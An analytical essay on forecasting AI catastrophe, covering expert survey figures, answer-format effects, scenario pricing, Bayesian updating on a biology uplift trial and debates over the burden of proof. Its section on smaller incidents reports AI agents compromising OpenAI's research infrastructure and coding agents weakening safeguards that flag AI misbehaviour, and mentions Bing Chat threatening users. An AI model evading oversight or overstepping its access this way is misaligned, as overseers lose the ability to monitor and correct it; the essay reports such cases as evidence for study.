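In LEAP's ninth survey, which ended on June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Panellists answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The median experts' answers were:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
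|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A forecaster can combine the panel's two forecasts for 2100, 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, by weighting each by the probability of that case. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, her estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If she gives rapid progress 60%, it is 6.8%. Tripling the probability of rapid progress therefore doesn't quite double the risk, and her estimate stays between 2% and 10% whatever probabilities she chooses. People who accept the panel's conditional forecasts can therefore have different views on timelines and still reach roughly similar estimates of the risk.

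This calculation is too simple because it leaves out moderate progress. If slow, moderate and rapid progress have probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, and the risk of catastrophe under moderate progress is 5%, the total risk is about 5.4%.

The experts gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller harmful AI event, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The larger catastrophe requires more than 800 million deaths, over 16 million times as many. Forecasters mostly expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They thought that if it happens at all, there is an even chance it happens by 2035.

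Ord and colleagues suggest checking models of catastrophe by counting the smaller disasters they also predict. This check works best when the same process causes both the smaller disasters and the catastrophe. A power failure that kills 60 people because an AI misread a sensor would count toward the 62%, but it would be little evidence about whether AI will try to take power.

In 2022 the XPT asked about an even more extreme outcome, AI causing human extinction by 2100. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, give the spread of answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*:

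| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but individual forecasts differ much more. An expert at the upper quartile gave a probability at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the lower quartile, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Quoting only a median hides most of this disagreement.

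### Percentages and odds

People's estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on the answer format. The XPT also surveyed the public, and college graduates asked for percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a follow-up in which people filled in the blank in "1 in ___" after seeing examples, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a one-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

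Two per cent is 1 in 50, so the estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000. No news about AI could reasonably have had such a large effect. Many people probably just meant "very unlikely" both times. When asked for a percentage, people often write 1 or 2 because they rarely use percentages with several zeros after the decimal point, but after reading about lightning and presidents, they will give odds of one in several million.

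The institute changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which had more effect. The examples may have made people's answers too low, just as percentages may have made them too high. Either answer on its own is therefore almost no evidence of what the public believes, and the experiment doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth than 2%.

Experts and superforecasters would probably be affected less, because they use probabilities more often and many had already thought about extinction. But even an effect a thousand times weaker would change estimates by a factor of 600, for example from 3% to 0.005%. A simple precaution is to ask for both formats and show people that 0.1% is the same as 1 in 1,000 before they commit to an answer. Asking them to compare risks also helps. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 2% chance may change her mind when she sees that this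 is thousands of times her chance of being killed by lightning.

### Pricing disasters that nobody has seen

All of these methods start with a disaster that somebody has already imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the bigger problem with AI is that analysts haven't imagined many of the ways it could go wrong. When a company tests a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a full list of what to look for with AI.

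The proposal builds on an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta. The description gave the street corner, time, wind direction, and amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium. Although no such attack had ever happened, an insurer could look up which of its customers had offices downwind.

Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, in repeated rounds. One group would write detailed accounts of disasters, including their causes and what might have prevented them. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how likely each disaster is and how much damage it would do. They would work independently of the writers, so that the people who invented a story wouldn't also decide how believable it was. Finally, decision-makers would combine the results. Each round would describe some events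 that nobody had imagined before, so that someone could at least try to estimate their risk.

The simplest version of the mathematics comes from insurance. If a type of disaster happens at a constant average rate, the expected yearly loss is that rate times the average loss per disaster. Suppose the underwriters price three stories:

| Imagined disaster | Yearly chance | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
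|---|---|---|---|
| AI error shuts down a regional power grid | 1 in 200 | $20 billion | $0.1 billion |
| AI-assisted cyberattack on the banking system | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
| AI-designed virus causes a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion |

The total is $1.6 billion a year, whereas an estimate based only on past events would be zero. But the total is still too low because it leaves out any scenario nobody has written, just as a chain of steps that covers only one route to disaster leaves out the other routes.

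The proposal could also calm some fears, since a vague worry may seem less likely once somebody has to explain exactly how it would happen. But detail can also make an event seem more likely. Professional analysts, for example, thought a diplomatic break was more likely when the question included an invasion of Poland. Independent underwriters aren't attached to the stories as their authors are, but the detail could still sway them when they read the stories.

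The terrorism precedent is also weaker than it looks, because insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate the damage if the bomb went off but not the probability that it would, which is the more disputed number for AI. Insurers are good at pricing common risks because mistakes lose them money. They have had no such practice with AI catastrophes, and an insurer that underpriced the risk of human extinction would never have to pay a claim. The method therefore seems most useful for disasters that would cause billions of dollars in damage, and for finding possibilities that other people have missed.

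### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If a forecaster said there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, a government would ask for her evidence, and they think governments should also ask for evidence behind AI extinction forecasts. They think there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

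People usually estimate the probability of an event by induction from similar past cases. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change its estimate of a driver's risk by 20%. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution or large accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

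Forecasters can instead deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, even though nobody has ever seen one hit the Earth, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable law connects small AI accidents to large ones.

The remaining option is subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the explanations that XPT participants gave and found that most were ordinary speculation about what AI might do. A forecaster's good record can be a reason to trust their subjective estimates, but skill at forecasting elections might not carry over to forecasting extinction, and ordinary scores barely change when a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

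To illustrate this, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never says less than 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions to identify the better one by Brier score with 95% confidence. Most of that number comes from giving them different questions, because luck on the ordinary ones outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only around 800 of those would be about events with a chance below 1%. Somebody could run that test with ordinary rare events, but it wouldn't show who is right about AI.

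Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they think it will change the world, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. Scoring rules may also push estimates up, because a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of her range, which isn't quite right. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 1%, her honest estimate is the average, about 0.5%, which also gives her the best expected score. This is close to the high end because the 1% possibility accounts for nearly all of the average.

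Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They argue that when a government restricts what people can do, for example by banning the release of open AI models, it owes them reasons they could accept. A panel's median forecast of 3% is a weak reason if nobody can explain where the number came from. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to academics or companies using such forecasts for their own purposes.

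Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has made one, but nobody can tell whether she means one in a hundred or one in a million. They add that many important events have no obvious reference class. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. By February 11 they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on February 24. This shows that people can make useful forecasts of unusual events, but there have been many invasions in history, and anyone could see the troops gathering at the border.

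A stronger part of the reply is that giving numbers helps people see what would change their minds. Suppose Maya puts the risk of human extinction from AI at one in a million and Tom puts it at 10%. They consider an AI cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. Maya gives this a 1% chance and would raise her estimate of extinction to one in 20,000 if it happened. Tom gives it an 80% chance and would raise his estimate only to 11%. Even if both estimates of extinction are badly wrong, they have found an event that would surprise Maya but not Tom, and they can watch for it.

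Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can currently show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.3%, so a policy that makes sense only at 3% is poorly supported. But the ratio between two estimates can be more reliable than either estimate. If LEAP's experts exaggerate every risk tenfold, the true chances of catastrophe by 2100 are 0.2% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress, and rapid progress is still five times as likely to lead to catastrophe. A government could consider that when deciding whether to subsidise faster AI development, provided that the experts don't exaggerate more about rapid progress than about slow. But it would need the actual probabilities to decide how much economic growth to give up for the extra safety.

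## Weighing present evidence about things that have not happened

Forecasters of AI in 2035 have to decide how much the trials, company records and economic statistics of 2026 should change their estimates. For any finding, they can ask how probable it would be if the development they are forecasting is coming, and how probable it would be if it isn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the finding.

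If a forecaster gives a claim a 20% chance, her odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A finding that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises her odds to 0.75, a probability of about 43%. A finding that is equally likely either way leaves her at 20%, however striking it is.

People often check whether an event fits their own forecast without checking whether it fits competing forecasts equally well. When a new model beats the last one at programming, that is almost no evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030 or in 2080, because people who expect either date predicted the improvement.

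### A trial that found no effect

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. All of them could use the internet, but only half could use AI. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off. Neither group was given a protocol, and both had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

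Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI made no significant difference.

Suppose an official had given a 30% chance that these models make a large difference to novices. Suppose also that the trial had a 60% chance of detecting a large effect if there was one, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there wasn't. A null result then had a 40% chance if the effect is real and a 95% chance if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 40/95, or 0.42. Multiplying her prior odds of 30/70 by this ratio gives odds of 0.18, which lowers her estimate to about 15%. A positive result would have had a ratio of 60/5, or 12, and raised her estimate to 84%.

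The null result is the weaker evidence because the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for a 90% chance of detecting one, expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Far fewer did. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The official's conclusion depends heavily on this figure:

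| Chance of detecting a real effect | Her belief after a null result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 73% | 11% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 36% | 22% |

She can learn more from the actual counts than from whether the difference was significant. Nine people finished, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group is 25%. If AI doubled the completion rate, about two-thirds of finishers should have come from the AI group, and the chance of exactly four is 10%. If AI tripled it, the chance is 4%. If she had put 30% on a doubling and 70% on no difference, she should now put about 15% on the doubling. If she had put the 30% on a tripling instead, she should now put about 6% on it.

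Other results from the trial suggest a smaller benefit. In the AI group 69% grew cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. They ran the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The official has lowered her probability of a large effect, but she should probably still shift most of the difference to a modest effect rather than to no effect.

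The trial also tested forecasts by biologists and superforecasters, who had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how many people would finish in both groups.

### From the models of 2025 to those of 2031

The official can't extend a conclusion about the models of 2025 to those of 2031 without a further premise about why the novices failed and whether that will change.

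There are two possible explanations for the trial's results. In the cloning task, AI often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which better models could fix. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because keeping cells alive depends on seeing how somebody else does it. Improving AI's written answers wouldn't help much with that, although AI that watches through a camera might. People who used AI more were also no better at growing cells, which suggests that novices couldn't always get what they needed from it.

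Suppose the official thinks that if AI doesn't already make a large difference, it has a 50% chance of doing so by 2031. If it already does, she assumes it still will. Before the trial, her forecast for 2031 was 30% + 0.5 × 70% = 65%. After it, her forecast is 15% + 0.5 × 85%, or about 58%. The trial halved the probability she gave to AI making a large difference in 2025, but lowered her forecast for 2031 by only about seven points. Most of that forecast now comes from the 50% assumption, which the trial hardly tested. Repeating the trial with the models of 2026 would help more, because two trials would start to show a trend.

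METR similarly separated present from future risk in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

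### When silence counts

The absence of a sign counts much against a claim only if the sign would probably have appeared by now were the claim true. If a claim implies an 80% chance of a sign by today, and the sign would never appear if the claim were false, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. If the claim implies only a 5% chance, the ratio is 0.95, so the sign's absence barely lowers the claim's probability.

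AI has so far had little measurable effect on economic growth or total employment. This is weak evidence against a transformation by 2040, because most people who expect one didn't expect it to show up in GDP by 2026, and electricity took decades to raise productivity. Suppose a forecaster gives the transformation a 40% chance. She thinks the chance of seeing no large effect by 2026 was 90% if the transformation is coming and 98% if it isn't. Her estimate should fall only to 38%. For no large effect by 2033, she might put the two probabilities at 35% and 90%, in which case seeing none by then should lower her original 40% to 21%.

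A lack of visible layoffs is stronger evidence against a forecast of mass unemployment by 2028 than against one for a later date, since layoffs on that scale should already have begun to show. Forecasters who expect large effects should write down when they expect the first signs, because otherwise they can say "not yet" indefinitely.

The absence of an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence still. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 1-in-25 risk of disaster, the chance of nine straight successes was 69%. If the risk was 1 in 1,000, the chance was 99%. An engineer who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should still have given the higher one a 41% chance of being correct before the tenth launch. For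 AI, even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave only a 1% chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. Both worried and unworried people therefore expected to get through 2026 without one.

Smaller incidents can be more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company discovered in July that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People who expect AI to seek power predicted incidents like these, but so did people who think of agents as unreliable software with too much access. The agents' reasons would be better evidence than the incidents.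 A sceptic would be much more surprised by an agent that removed a safeguard to avoid being watched than by one that removed it because it was slowing down a task.

Outsiders also have to allow for signs that somebody saw but didn't publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Suppose a dangerous tendency in AI would have had an 80% chance of causing a serious incident by now, but companies would publish only 30% of such incidents. The public would then have had a 24% chance of hearing about one, so the silence ratio is 0.76 instead of the 0.2 it would be if companies published every incident.

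### Two readings of the same figures

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon the effects arrive will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology. AI may well find new drugs faster, for example, but testing a drug on patients still takes years. They treat such bottlenecks as changeable, and want to know how to speed up drug testing.

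They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their first tests examined whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers.

This slow-change reading goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay argues that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are. The strongest version of the argument is that almost everything people want from AI depends at some point on a hospital, court, factory or school, and these have never changed as fast as software.

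Others expect automated AI research to accelerate everything. Their best argument is that AI research needs none of those institutions. It happens on computers, inside companies that want it to go faster, and nobody has to approve a new algorithm before researchers try it. AI that becomes far more capable this way might speed up the hospitals and factories too. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from that estimate puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the development of its successors, less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible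 bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work provide some of the best evidence for testing these views. EconoTimes gives the estimated share of research tasks that AI agents completed without human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

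People who expect acceleration can point out that the October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on the shorter ones. The length of task that agents complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, in line with METR's benchmark.

Those who expect slow change can reply that the agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

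OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. That alone could raise the overall success rate substantially. If agents did only monitoring and one other kind of work, and got no better at either, raising monitoring from 10% to 39% of tasks would lift the overall success rate from 30% to 46%.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the same data to argue against fast forecasts. Naam extrapolates from benchmarks to an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for September. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's real work, which works out to about 12 minutes. He also finds that the horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

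Part of this gap comes from how Naam extrapolates. Extending METR's trend gives 6 to 10 hours for December, only 30 to 50 times as long as 12 minutes. An 80% threshold is also a harsh test of messy work. Naam responds to a criticism that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80%. Still, the gap is so large that a benchmark horizon of eight hours doesn't show that AI can reliably do a day of a researcher's work.

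These figures barely help us decide between slow change and acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to improve quickly, so a doubled success rate does not surprise them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) even told readers who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. This is consistent, but because their view fits both good and bad models, it has to be tested on something other than model quality.

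The table lists some observations that would help. The probabilities are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

| Observation | Chance if change is slow | Chance if AI research accelerates everything | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, a new model beats its predecessors at programming | 99% | 99% | 1 | 1 |
| By the end of 2027, expert reviewers accept agents' open-ended research papers as often as people's | 25% | 75% | 3 | 0.33 |
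| By the end of 2028, OpenAI's agents complete 80% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | 35% | 80% | 2.3 | 0.31 |
| By the end of 2030, new drugs take a third less time to get from first human trial to approval | 10% | 35% | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| By the end of 2032, American output per hour has grown by 5% a year for two years running | 3% | 40% | 13 | 0.62 |

A productivity boom would be the strongest evidence, but we would learn little from its absence, and nobody will know whether one has happened until the early 2030s. The research papers are better to watch for now, because the result will come soon and will be informative either way. A forecaster shouldn't multiply all these ratios together, because the observations aren't independent. An agent that can write a good paper can probably also finish a day's task.

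The outcome could also be mixed. If the agents' papers pass review in 2027 but drug trials still take as long as ever in 2030, AI research will have sped up without speeding up everything else. Most of what someone worried about losing control of AI feared would then have happened, even though an economist might see very little change.

### How much evidence policy should wait for

Governments often have to act before observations like these come in. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in January 2025, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may be useless or unnecessary. But if they wait for strong evidence, AI may improve so suddenly that it is too late to prepare.

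Bommasani and 16 co-authors lean towards waiting, at least for the most drastic measures. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), they argue that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting a policy that commits it heavily. They ask for research like Hong and colleagues' on marginal risk, meaning how much danger AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine. They also want an advance plan of which policies would suit which circumstances. The case for waiting is that a ban or a licensing system is costly and hard to undo, and that a government acting on a mistaken theory may prevent a lot of good without making anyone safer.

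Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose and pay for much of the research. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no record until it happens. They compare the demand for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for years. They also complain that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't list.

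The comparison with tobacco is weaker than it looks, because companies facing regulation will ask for more evidence whether or not their product is dangerous. The request therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The history of tobacco shows only that a government can't take such a request as reassurance, not that AI resembles cigarettes.

Casper and colleagues' better argument separates rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. Lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay banning a type of model, but it is a bad reason to delay requiring developers to register their largest models, report incidents, assess risks and protect whistleblowers, since these rules produce the missing evidence. Their paper lists 15 measures of this kind. By February 2025 the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of them, while Britain and the United States had each adopted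 one.

A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence that AI is safe when companies have to report them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has a dangerous tendency, and an 80% chance that such a tendency would have caused a serious incident by now. If companies publish 30% of such incidents and she hears of none, her estimate should fall only to 16%. If the law requires reporting and 90% of incidents become public, hearing of none should lower her estimate to 6.5%. People who think AI is safe therefore also have a reason to want mandatory reporting, because their opponents could no longer say that companies are hiding incidents.

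Casper and colleagues are a little too quick to call the costs negligible. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment can take months, which will burden a small developer more than OpenAI. They accept that the information could lead to stricter rules later, but argue that a democracy shouldn't be shielded from information. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. In a 2025 version of their argument, published in *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues say that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts what developers can build.

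Some risks will stay unclear however much evidence governments ask for. In *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel (2022) considers threats that at first seem to have roughly a 10% chance of causing an existential disaster. He thinks that if people could understand such a threat much better, there is a 90% chance they would worry less about it. To be consistent with the initial 10% estimate, they would have to worry much more in the remaining cases. If the estimate falls to 1% nine times out of ten, it has to rise to 91% the other time, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%.

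Suppose ten threats all start at 10%, and researchers can properly investigate only five of them. Four or five of those will probably fall to 1%, while the other five stay at 10%. The remaining worries will then mostly be threats that are hard to study, even though they looked no more dangerous than the others at the start. So if AI is still on such a list after years of argument, that is little evidence that it is more dangerous than the threats that have dropped off. It isn't a reason to go below 10% either, because nobody has learned enough to justify a lower estimate. Laboratory trials can gradually settle how much AI helps a novice to make a virus. Nobody has an equally direct test of whether a superhuman AI would hide its goals, so that worry is likely to last longer, whether or not it is justified.

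## Who has to prove what

When evidence is as thin as it is about a superhuman AI's goals, arguments about what to do often become arguments about who has to prove their case. The burden of proof determines which side loses if neither proves its case. The standard of proof is how strong a case has to be to succeed.

The burden of proof matters most when the standard is high. If the standard is 95%, the side with the burden wins only if its claim is at least 95% likely to be true. So when a danger is between 5% and 95% likely, whichever side has the burden loses, whether it is warning of the danger or denying it. With a standard of just over 50%, the burden decides the result only when the probability is close to 50%.

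Courts, scientists and regulators have all had to settle both questions, and they have done so differently:

| Setting | Who has to make the case | How strong it has to be | What happens if nobody makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal court | The prosecutor | Beyond reasonable doubt | The defendant goes free |
| Civil court | Usually the person who sues | More likely than not | The claim fails |
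| Science | The researcher who reports an effect | In many fields, a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time | Other researchers carry on as before |
| Drug approval | The company | Good trials showing that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | The drug stays off the market |
| Nuclear power and aviation | The operator or manufacturer | A detailed argument that a serious accident is extremely unlikely | The reactor stays shut, or the aircraft stays on the ground |

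Such rules also let people stop looking for more evidence. Munthe (2019) points out in *The Black Hole Challenge* that at some point deciding matters more than becoming more certain, and a fixed rule saves everyone from having to justify stopping at exactly that point.

Both sides of the AI debate can find a precedent in the table. People who see a ban on powerful AI as a punishment will want the government to prove its case, as a prosecutor must, while people who see releasing powerful AI as selling a drug will want the developer to prove it safe. The drug comparison fits in that an AI developer, like a drug company, knows more about its product than anyone else and can test it before release. But a drug company can try its product on a few thousand patients, whereas nobody can run a trial to find out whether AI will take over.

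A builder who has to prove that a system is safe can still get the proof wrong. A large American study in 1975 predicted that a nuclear reactor's core would suffer serious damage about once in 20,000 years of operation. Over roughly the first 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, it happened ten times, or about once in 1,500 reactor-years.

### Acting without believing

People can act against a danger without believing it is real, just as a jury can acquit a defendant without believing he is innocent. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody tells him to stop because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should obviously put it down.

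*Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on two institutions that treat errors in opposite ways. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas thinks scientists should also consider what happens if they are wrong.

That is good advice for deciding what to do with a finding, such as how carefully to check it or whether to issue a warning, but not for estimating the probability itself. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of some catastrophe is 0.5% but reports 2% because it would be so terrible. An official has already decided, for the same reason, to act on any risk above 1%. She will act when she shouldn't, because both of them have adjusted for how bad the catastrophe would be.

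### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning what we lose by acting against a danger that isn't real. Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning how much worse off we are if we fail to act against a real one. If we act, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If we don't, it is *pM*. Acting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

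*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the standard in most civil cases. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, so 91% is one way to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%.

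The costs of a false alarm and a miss depend on the proposed action as well as the danger. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and is certain to prevent a disaster that would otherwise do $1 trillion of damage. A false alarm costs $10 billion and a miss costs a net $990 billion, so the rule is worth adopting if the disaster is more than 1% likely. If the rule had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the threshold would be 10%. If it always worked but cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 20%. Someone who thinks the disaster is 3% likely should support the first version and reject the other two. The standard of proof for AI risk is therefore low for making companies report incidents, higher for making them delay a release, and much higher for a ban.

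The cost of a false alarm is easy to underestimate, because precautions often outlast the reasons for them. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson gives the example of the lifetime ban on blood donations from men who have sex with men, which countries around the world imposed in the early 1980s to keep HIV out of the blood supply. Better tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one in 2020. If a rule costs $10 billion a year and officials keep it for ten years instead of the two they expected, a false alarm costs $100 billion instead of $20 billion. An expiry date would help if the people who wanted to renew the rule then had to make the case for it.

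The formula doesn't determine how bad a miss would be. Some people think human extinction would be so bad that almost any probability of it justifies almost any precaution, but this reasoning creates problems when the probability is tiny.

### The case for putting the burden on those who warn

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, because a government owes reasons to those whose freedom it limits, especially when the restrictions fall mostly on a few people. They therefore examine why forecasts of catastrophe might be too high but not why they might be too low. They would scrutinise low forecasts in the same way if anyone used them to justify restrictions. They want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

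A reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of catastrophe, since that is also a confident forecast about something unprecedented. And if policies should be worth having when the risk is negligible, they should also be worth having when it is high. The reader is right, and the appeal to freedom has a similar weakness. A family living next to a chemical plant can reasonably reject the owner's belief that the plant is safe, so a government that lets it open also owes the family reasons they could accept.

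Another argument for putting the burden of proof on those who warn of a danger is that speculation has no natural limit. Hansson points out that almost any action could start a conflict that ends in war, and that any new medicine could have unpredicted lethal side effects. In 1969 there was a scare that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the water on Earth into more of itself and kill everything. Scientists soon showed that it didn't exist. If a bare possibility were enough to stop research, chemists could never make a new compound, because any new compound might conceivably set off a reaction that destroys the ozone layer.

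This argument is strong against someone who says only that AI could kill us, but much weaker against someone who explains how. Carlsmith's six steps may be wrong, but critics can examine each one, and nobody has yet refuted them the way chemists refuted polywater.

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, adds that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on futures that are hard to believe in. He writes mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, and describes arguments that begin with something that might become possible and end by treating it as if it were on its way. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But some enthusiasts go from there to calling anyone who doubts that the research will succeed an accomplice to murder now. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where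 people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then discussed what to do.

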